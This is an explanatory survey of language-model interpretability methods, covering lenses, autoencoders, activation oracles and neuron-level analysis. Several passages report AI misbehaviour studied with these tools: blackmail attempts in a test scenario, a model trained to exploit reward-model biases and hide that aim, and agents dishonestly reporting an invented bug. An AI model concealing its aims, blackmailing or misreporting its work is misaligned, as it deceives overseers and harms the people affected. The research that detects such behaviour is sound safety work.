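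Researchers compare models by measuring the length of an entry's direction in each. If the length is 3 in one model and 1 in another, the first has a 75% share and the feature belongs mainly to it. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses these shares, corrected for the models' widths, to study a method in which a model learns from another model's feedback on text that the learner wrote. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the comparison to models with different designs.

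Crosscoders are worst at handling features that exist in only one model, which are often the ones researchers most want to find. One shared entry can reduce the error in both models, so training favours shared features and may miss exclusive ones. The sparsity penalty can also make a shared feature look exclusive, which is why *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* used a variant of the top-k rule instead. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive features tended to be active unusually often and to respond to several unrelated things. The dictionary was supposed to separate polysemantic activity into single meanings, but it did this least well where the two models differed.

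## What do the tools that turn hidden states into words show?

Some tools express hidden states in the model's own vocabulary, so they don't need the labelling step that sparse autoencoders require. They apply the unembedding matrix to states from earlier layers, with or without a correction. Newer tools use a second language model trained to describe a hidden state in whole sentences.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

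The simplest tool, the logit lens, treats an intermediate hidden state h as if it were the last one:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U Norm(h))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix. In the two-number model from the worked example, the state after attention is (1.5, 0.7). Without normalisation, the logit lens gives Paris a logit of 1.5 and Rome 0.7, so Paris is ahead before the feed-forward block runs.

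The method works well in late layers because the final state is a running sum and few additions remain. In earlier layers, the model can store information in a form that the unembedding cannot decode, as long as a later layer converts it. Suppose an early state is (0, 1), and later layers respond to its second number by adding (2, −1). The final state is (2, 0), so the model answers "Paris", but applying the logit lens to the early state gives "Rome".

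*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out that a question was about Mars and then give the planet's colour. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers. Below 58% of the model's depth, the lens produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

The tuned lens is meant to correct this. For each layer, researchers fit a linear map and a constant vector so that the readout matches the model's final output. It predicts the next token better than the logit lens at every depth, but it tends not to show the intermediate steps. On the Mars question, its top prediction was "red" from 38% of the depth onwards, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. In the earliest layers, nearly all of its advantage came from the constant vector, which is the same for every input and so carries no information about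 the text.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, is designed to show which words a model would become more likely to produce, now or later, if an intermediate state changed slightly.

A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which number i of the final state changes with number j of the earlier state. In the example with the early state (0, 1), the later layers add twice the second number to the first and set the second to zero. The Jacobian therefore has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 0). Multiplying it by (0, 1) gives (2, 0), which the unembedding correctly maps to "Paris".

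In a real model, the layers in between are nonlinear, so the Jacobian is different for every text. The J-lens uses an average:

J(l) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t), over many prompts and all positions t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U Norm(J(l) h))

Because t′ can be later than t, the average includes effects that reach future words through attention. Replacing J(l) with the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, gives the logit lens.

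Averaging a state's effects over several texts separates what it generally disposes the model to say from its effects in a particular text. Suppose that strengthening a certain direction raises the logit of "spider" by 1 in three different texts. In each text it also raises the logit of one other word by 1.5: "eight" in a text about legs, "silk" in one about webs, and "scream" in one about fear. Averaged over all three, the increase is 1 for "spider" and only 0.5 for each of the other words. From the first text alone, the direction would seem to stand for "eight".

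Anthropic's researchers built the lens from 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. Ten prompts were enough to beat the other two lenses, and adding more brought modest gains. This may be partly because a single prompt of this length contains 8,256 pairs of positions, so a small sample covers many uses of a state. Building the lens takes one backward pass per prompt for each of the d numbers in the final state. Reading a state then takes only one matrix multiplication before the usual unembedding.

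The researchers wrote six sets of prompts to compare the three lenses. Each prompt required the model to compute a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the input nor the output. The J-lens found these concepts most reliably in all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step factual questions and larger for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and misspelt words. In most layers, the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which fits its purpose of showing what the model is computing before it reaches an answer.

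Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study and now leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, offers an explanation for this success in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" at the token "Jordan", before the text shows which fact will be needed. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but could plausibly appear later, so a lens that counts effects on later words can find it more easily. In the numerical tests, versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

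### What belongs to the J-space

Each row of W_U J(l) is a d-dimensional vector, called a J-lens vector, that corresponds to one vocabulary token. There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, and weighted sums of them can usually produce any hidden state. The J-space therefore includes only the states that are sums of at most k J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights, where k is usually 25 or less.

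Suppose the J-lens vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and k is 1. The J-space then consists of three rays from the origin. The closest point on these rays to the state (2, 1) is (2, 0), so (2, 0) is the state's J-space component and (0, 1) is the remainder. The J-space component is the larger part in this example, but in Claude Sonnet 4.5 it never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in hidden states.

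The number 25 was chosen because about that many J-lens vectors helped to rebuild a typical state in the layers where the readouts make sense, roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Further vectors helped no more than random directions did. The researchers call these layers the workspace layers, after global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once.

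Twenty-five active vectors may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the top 25 of the readout in at least one workspace layer, and only one or two made the top 25 at any given layer. When the list contained 80 words from one category, such as animals, nearly all of them appeared once the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet reached. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, argue that the active vectors are better understood as several descriptions of one situation than as dozens of independent contents.

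### Reporting a thought and controlling it

In the first set of experiments, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was prominent in the J-lens readout, and the model duly answered "Soccer". They then exchanged the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors in the hidden states:

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

The columns of V are the two J-lens vectors, and its pseudoinverse, V⁺, is used to calculate how much of each vector the state contains, allowing for their overlap. The edit doesn't change the part of the state at right angles to both vectors. After the swap, the model answered "Rugby".

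This result is partly built into the method, since the lens selects vectors for their influence on words. In a stricter test, the researchers obtained concept vectors without the lens, from the model's hidden states just before it answered requests such as "Tell me about rugby". They split each vector into its J-space component, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder, then scaled both to the same size. Swapping the J-space component brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

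The model could also report something it was not about to say. The researchers told it that someone might have implanted a thought, and added the "lightning" vector to the hidden states of the user's message. The model wrote "lightning" only when it came to name the thought. Across many concepts, it named the right one in most trials.

To test deliberate control, the researchers asked the model to copy a sentence about a painting while thinking about something else. When the other task was to work out 3² − 2, the model wrote only the sentence, but the readout at the copied words showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven".

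The evidence for control is weaker than this example suggests. For such arithmetic and for thinking of an item in a category, mentioning the target in the prompt put it into the J-space almost as often as telling the model to focus on it. Telling the model not to think about the target also made little difference. The target appeared much less often when the model was told it was irrelevant than when it was only mentioned, so the model has some control, but the effect depends heavily on the wording.

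An experiment inspired by a suggestion from Dehaene and Naccache gives causal evidence that the same word in a readout can play different roles at different depths. The model read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and was told to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but when it was told to name a different country, it wrongly answered "France" about five times as often. Removing the vector from the late workspace layers made "France" less likely under both instructions.

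### Swapping a step of silent reasoning

To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to identify the animal and then recall how many legs it has, but it writes only the number. In the middle layers, the J-lens showed "spider". When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps changed the answer to match the new intermediate concept in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

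The "spider" vector might contain some of the vector for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer without involving any reasoning. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, as expected if the model used that concept to work out the answer.

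They then repeated the split between J-space and the remainder, using vectors built from other prompts that implied the same intermediate concept. The table compares the results with those for reporting a chosen item.

| Swap along | Reported item: new one in top five | Two-step question: answer follows swap |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the other vector | 59% | 61% |
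| Remainder of the other vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the last row, the researchers kept the relevant J-lens amounts at their original values in every layer. Most of the remainder's effect disappeared, so the remainder had worked mainly by changing the J-space in later layers. For these tasks, a small part of the hidden state has most of the influence on the answer.

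Nanda considered another explanation, in which the model never takes the second step. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, it could add a general "Frenchness" direction to a "capital city" direction and get Paris. Swapping France for another country would then change the answer only because France and Paris share a direction. The difference in depth is evidence against this explanation in Claude. But when Nanda's team built a J-lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions this model could answer were too easy to require two real steps.

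The team reproduced the results for multilingual prompts and misspelt words, and found a weak effect on verbal reports. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because the model was less capable or the replication contained mistakes. Nanda is still convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives approximate access to it, but is less sure of the details and of how far they generalise.

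When Claude Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top J-lens readout was 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. This result has independent support, because vectors made from differences between average hidden states, without any J-lens, had their effects at the same depths.

A workspace should also make one piece of information available for many purposes. The researchers swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and all three answers changed to match. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 when the swaps were made at double strength. Country swaps worked best, and number-word swaps worked poorly. Swaps failed more often when the original concept was weak in the J-space, so the model may have represented it in some other way.

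### What survives without the J-space

Much of the information a model has about a text influences its output without passing through the J-space. When Claude read a Spanish passage, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, which made Claude name French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

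The character count that Claude uses to break lines is an even clearer case. When Sonnet 4.5 was continuing a text, no numbers appeared in its J-lens readout, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When it was asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model can therefore use information that does not appear in the readout.

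The researchers also suppressed the J-space as a whole. At each position in a range of layers, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors, sparing those for the ten likeliest next words to avoid blocking the answer directly. This had almost no effect on performance in multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage. Performance on two-step reasoning fell to nearly zero under the strongest suppression, and performance on summarising, translating and writing sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

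Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not depend on the J-space. The detailed results are more mixed. With the J-space suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 could still answer multiple-choice knowledge questions, but it scored below Haiku 4.5 on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the fact itself. The researchers call the tasks the model can still do "automatic", but they cannot predict which tasks those will be. They also suggest that "automatic" could be defined as not depending on the J-space, which would make it true by definition that automatic tasks do not need it.

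### Reading what a model does not say

The J-lens can show intermediate conclusions, so it may help explain a model's behaviour when its written output does not. In the blackmail scenario, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in Sonnet 4.5's readout before the model wrote anything. When researchers removed the vectors for such words, the share of responses that mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

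Nanda is cautious about this experiment because the intervention also makes the model less likely to write words like "fake". Once a model writes that a scenario is a test, that sentence influences everything it writes afterwards. The rise in blackmail could therefore come partly from the model not writing that sentence, rather than entirely from a change in what it had inferred.

Nanda was more impressed by a test on a model trained to hide an aim. Other researchers had trained it to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the J-lens readout at the start of its answers, even to unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" The J-lens showed neither word in an ordinary version of the model, and the logit lens showed neither in the trained one. But Nanda warns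 that training a model for such a test can make it represent the topic it was trained on everywhere, so hidden aims in ordinary models may be harder to find.

Another experiment used training to change the J-space. The researchers interrupted unfinished tasks with a request to reflect and trained Haiku 4.5 to respond with ethical considerations. They tested the model without these interruptions. On 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, the model's dishonesty score in reporting on the work fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the bug as real. Removing 176 J-lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. On a second test, which used role-play with deceptive instructions, removing such vectors reversed only part of the improvement.

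### Where the lens goes blank

The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens in the vocabulary. "Blackmail" is more than one token in Claude, so the lens can show only "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. Qwen's vocabulary, by contrast, includes Chinese tokens for whole phrases. Nanda's team found tokens meaning "what does it mean" at ambiguous sentences, such as lines that might belong to a poem. Subtracting their vectors made the model less likely to recognise puns and rhymes, though simply removing them had little effect. The finding is preliminary, and the researchers chose the test sentences because these tokens were prominent there.

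*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes two extensions for longer expressions. The template lens averages the hidden states at the end of passages that lead up to a particular word, then adjusts for how states normally vary. It found intermediate concepts of one to four tokens about equally well, while the J-lens did much worse on the longer ones. But the template lens sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and it needs a list of words in advance. The oracle lens needs no list because it uses a model trained to propose phrases. Its phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in Haiku 4.5's states, after a rescaling that gives all directions equal weight. At one point in the blackmail scenario, it produced "expose his affair and", which is much easier to interpret than "black".

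In roughly the first third of the network, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. The early layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or the average Jacobian may be too inaccurate to be useful so far from the output. To look for a change without using the lens, the researchers mixed the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the hidden state varied smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the mixture varied. The hidden states therefore do start to behave differently around the depth where the readouts become meaningful, but this does not rule out earlier content that the lens misses.

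Even a clear readout, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", is only a list and does not show how the model relates the concepts. Some readouts in the middle layers make no sense to anyone. The words in a list may also come from more than one mechanism. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, accept that the J-lens finds representations with special access to report and reasoning, but they are less certain that these form one connected workspace. Because the lens selects anything that tends to affect future words, representations could appear together even if they influence later processing by separate routes.

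### Describing a hidden state in sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces a written description instead of a list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a hidden state h in place of a token's embedding and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ. Training tries to make the two vectors match:

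loss = average of |h − ĥ|²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the state accurately. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is zero if the reconstruction ĥ is always the average state and one if it is always perfect. The finished NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

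The loss does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be considering at a given point in a text. They then tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. None of this reduced the reconstruction score much, so most of the useful information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. The initial summaries may still have biased what the verbaliser writes about.

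On five tests where the researchers knew what information a state should contain, an NLA's descriptions became more informative as training went on. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test with Opus 4.6. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they measure an NLA's progress but not whether it is better than simpler methods.

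Researchers can edit a description to test whether what it describes affects the model's output. At the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the NLA's description of Opus 4.6's hidden state mentioned a planned rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into vectors. Adding the difference between these vectors to the original state changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The description therefore reflected something that influenced the next line, though the edit did not always produce a coherent new plan.

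### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLA descriptions often contained false claims about the input text, and that the rate of these claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

The descriptions' claims about the general theme were more often right than their claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. All these comparisons used claims about the text, which anyone can verify, so they do not show how often claims about the model's own reasoning are invented.

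To get round this, the researchers tested whether descriptions changed when the model had more or less reason to suspect a test. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any description mentioned an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it was being tested. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Making prompts more realistic tended to lower the share of flagged responses. But in the blackmail scenario, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, so the method can miss suspicion that a model goes on to put in writing.

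NLAs also helped an automated investigator examine a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had the same kind of concealed aim, to exploit reward models. With an NLA, the investigator could identify the cause without searching the training data, while a sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text did not reliably help. However, the verbaliser started as a copy of the model under investigation, whose weights already contained knowledge of the planted story, so some of what it wrote could have come from those weights instead of the hidden state. But NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned the model's individual biases and not reward models, which suggests that the hidden state also mattered.

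The method requires a lot of computation. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, and each description requires about 500 tokens of output. Reading every token of a long conversation this way is impractical, but a J-lens can do it with little computation.

### Asking questions about a hidden state

Activation oracles, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in December 2025, answer a researcher's questions about a hidden state, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers can therefore ask directly about a property that a general description might leave out. The oracles are trained on hidden states paired with questions whose answers are known from the original text, so they have to generalise to questions for which nobody has a reliable answer.

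Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles from NLA verbalisers, and these did better than an oracle trained from the unmodified language model. Another preparation, in which the model learned to reproduce the tokens just before a hidden state, needed less compute and was often as good. Simply rewording a question could raise or lower scores by about 10%. Asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. Training on a single, narrow set of questions probably made both problems worse. The researchers also found an oracle's inventions harder to recognise than an NLA's, because the question hints at what would sound plausible. An oracle asked whether the model takes a user to be Russian can guess from the question, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian without prompting had no such hint.

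## Can individual neurons be read directly?

Sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders and activation oracles are extra networks that add their own errors to descriptions of a model. Reading the model's own neurons would avoid these errors. It would also explain much of what hidden states contain, because each feed-forward block adds a sum of its neurons' output vectors to the residual stream. For several years, most researchers thought individual neurons were too confusing to study this way. In the autumn of 2026, researchers at Anthropic and at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that the field had given up too soon.

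### How a gated neuron works

In the simplest feed-forward block, a neuron computes one dot product with the hidden state and passes the result through a nonlinear function. Most current language models use gated neurons instead, usually in a design called SwiGLU. A gated neuron computes two dot products with the normalised state x, passes the first through a function called SiLU, and multiplies the two results:

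g = w_gate · x

u = w_up · x

a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^−g)

addition to the residual stream = a × w_out

Training sets the vectors w_gate, w_up and w_out, which then stay the same for every text, while the neuron's activation, a, changes. SiLU leaves a large positive number almost unchanged but turns any negative number into one between 0 and about −0.28. So g acts as a gate that lets u through when g is well above zero and blocks most of it when g is well below.

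| g | u | Activation a |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

Suppose this neuron belongs to the two-number model from the worked example and has the output vector (0.2, −0.1). In the first row of the table, it adds (1.14, −0.57) to the hidden state, which favours Paris over Rome. In the second row, it adds (−1.14, 0.57), which favours Rome. A neuron can therefore have two uses, one for each sign of its activation, and researchers call these signs its poles. But it can only add a multiple of one fixed vector. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, therefore calls a neuron a "context-gated steering vector".

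SiLU gives exactly zero only when g is zero, so almost every neuron adds at least a little at every token. When researchers call neurons sparse, they mean that the model works nearly as well with the weaker activations set to zero.

### Why researchers turned away from neurons

A well-known example of a neuron that is hard to interpret comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014. The neuron responded strongly to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues reported that the signal for a car in the same model seemed to spread into a group of neurons for dogs. They interpreted this as superposition, meaning that the network had too few neurons to represent everything separately, so it stored information about cars in the dog neurons in a form that later neurons could still use.

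Early results from language models looked even worse. Cammarata recalls two scores from 2023 in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. When Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of their one-layer transformer on a scale up to 14, the median neuron scored 0 because the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

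In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) mention two further reasons. Representations appeared to change from one layer to the next, so a neuron in layer 5 and one in layer 20 might not represent information in the same way. Facts also seemed to be spread over many neurons, which would make individual facts hard to find or edit. If superposition caused these problems, it made sense to first train a second network to separate the overlapping representations, and most of the field did so.

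### Cammarata's case

Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the evidence from InceptionV1. They had studied its neurons partly by using an algorithm to adjust artificial images until a neuron responded as strongly as possible. The training data contained so many cats and dogs that the algorithm tended to add whiskers and fur whether or not they were needed to activate the neuron, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on Cammarata's essay. Cammarata's team changed the algorithm to stay closer to the activity that real photographs produce. They also looked at what pushed each neuron's activity in the opposite direction.

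With these methods, the cat-and-car neuron was found to respond to V shapes. A fox's pointed face, a jet of flame and the spray from a fireboat all activated it, and round objects had the opposite effect. The supposed dog neurons responded to anything symmetrical that faced the camera, including cars, and passed this information to separate circuits for cars and dogs. Cammarata adds that no later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons that supposedly hid the car, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

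In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to an architecture whose deep layers trained poorly. With later architectural improvements, at the same model size and with the same training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger model had several for particular kinds, but these neurons did not mix unrelated things.

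高 describes a more extreme test, in which the team cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons were still interpretable. One detected curves and rings, replacing ten detectors that had each covered curves at a different angle. This is evidence against the idea that any shortage of neurons leads to arbitrary mixtures, but the layer may have been an easy case. In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, superposition appeared only when features were rarely active. Curves are common in photographs and resemble one another, so broader detectors may have been the best use of ten neurons. A harder test would involve rare, unrelated facts, which a language model has to store in large numbers.

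Cammarata proposes that most of the remaining apparent mixtures come from "recursive generalization". As a neuron develops, it takes on new uses close to its existing ones, and these lead to further uses. One neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If so, a researcher can follow the connections between a neuron's uses, whereas under superposition one use gives no clue to the others.

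People can find a connection between almost any two things once they know the result. In an illustration that 高 repeats, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers comes to respond to other yellow objects, round ones, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli. Such a loose chain would be weak evidence if someone had worked it out only from the finished neuron. The order in which the uses appear during training is better evidence. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1, followed the hardest neurons to interpret that were available, and reports that they came to respond to things related to those they already responded to.

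For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in this model do a single main job, though many also have related minor uses. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, gave similar results.

Cammarata warns against relying too much on these numbers, which depend on what counts as one job and on how many of a neuron's weak activations the researchers include. For example, the weak activations of a neuron for Donald Trump also cover MAGA hats and associates, and those of a neuron for the Titanic cover steam engines and other voyages. The tools can also make a neuron appear to have a second job when it doesn't. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated uses because it often predicts that the word "boat" comes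 next, and the tool used only the preceding text. In the small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of strong activations were not arbitrary mixtures. The essay includes an overall score mainly because early reviewers wanted one.

The 1.7% figure from 2023 and the 90% figure from 2026 come from different models, tools and criteria, so the increase doesn't measure progress on one scale. Counting each pole separately also contributes to the increase, since a neuron with one meaning when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two clear poles.

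### Pruning neurons and predicting them

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, tests the idea more systematically. It describes three ways neurons could have proved unsuitable for study. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, so that only groups could be interpreted. Each neuron might respond strongly to unrelated inputs. Or descriptions of neurons might be too vague to predict their activity.

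The researchers used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, where each feed-forward block consists of many small blocks called experts and a router sends each token to only a few of them. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero for every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile of their range or below the 3rd, so it is most important for an explanation to cover the strong activations.

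To find out what those activations do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons used them. They then grouped the occasions when a neuron played the same role in the computation and called each group a mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For instance, one neuron's main mode was for Colorado, but it also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Some neurons were genuinely polysemantic.

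*NeuronScope* (2026) starts from the opposite view, that neurons are polysemantic, but treats them in a similar way. It uses language models to divide a neuron's activations into clusters by meaning, such as one for causation and another for the use of prepositions, and explains each cluster separately. Tigges and colleagues would still call a neuron with a few identifiable uses interpretable, so part of the disagreement is about how to describe such a neuron.

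Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines because finding a few modes in a neuron would mean little if the same analysis found equally few in any direction chosen at random. Some independent evidence supports treating neurons as special. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. The researchers used the neurons to trace which parts of a model caused a particular output, without first training a dictionary.

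Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a description of each. They then gave the descriptions to another model, the judge, for several tests:

- The judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, when the alternative was random text.
- The judge estimated the neuron's activation token by token. The researchers removed the neuron and put these estimates in its place, which repaired 73% of the damage that it was possible to repair. This applies to strong activations only.
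- Using the description, a model could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy because random text is usually about something else, so even a description that is much too broad would do well. Labels for sparse autoencoder entries have the same weakness. The other two tests are harder to pass with a broad description. To estimate activity at each token, the judge has to know which words in a relevant passage matter, and text that sets a new record for the neuron's activity has to contain what the neuron responds to most.

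### What neurons add to the output

A neuron may look confusing from the texts that activate it but simple from its output. In part 1 of their study, Shone and Dunlap read neurons' output vectors with the J-lens, which shows the words a vector makes more likely. They checked their readings by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made "John" more likely both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the Gospel of John. Someone who looked only at the subjects of these texts would call the neuron polysemantic. An existing automated description of when it activates didn't mention John. The sign of the activation matters too. This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice it adds positive multiples of −w_out, and anyone who interpreted w_out itself would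 be reading the opposite direction.

In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't rule out polysemantic neurons, because a neuron can be active for many unrelated reasons and still contribute only one concept each time. That may be enough for predicting what the model will write, but a researcher still has to look at the neuron's input to know why it was active. The usual limits of the J-lens also apply.

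Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This is a little surprising, because Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoders had shown the directions of many features changing gradually with depth. Both results can be true if the directions change slowly enough for a vector to have a similar effect some distance from its original layer. If output vectors do keep roughly the same meaning, researchers can compare neurons in different layers without first learning a mapping between the layers.

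The study confirms the old observation that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still read how the model recalled it. Removing a fact remains difficult because there is no single neuron to delete.

Part 2 of the study tested neurons on practical tasks in open models. Neurons selected without labelled examples usually detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that a model had learned during fine-tuning. The detection results resemble those for sparse autoencoders, which also did worse than an ordinary probe when labels were available.

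### Larger models need more neurons

Goodfire's pruning figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning every token passes through every neuron, and six were mixtures of experts. The study measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

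Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needed about 20 times as many. The number needed also rose with model size in the other three dense families.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
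|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are compatible with the claim that a typical neuron is readable, because the study did not examine what the neurons mean. But even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect one-line label, a full explanation of the model's prediction for a single token would have 286,000 lines, and many of those neurons would interact. Researchers interested in one particular answer may need far fewer lines, since most of what a model computes at a token is irrelevant to any given question about it.

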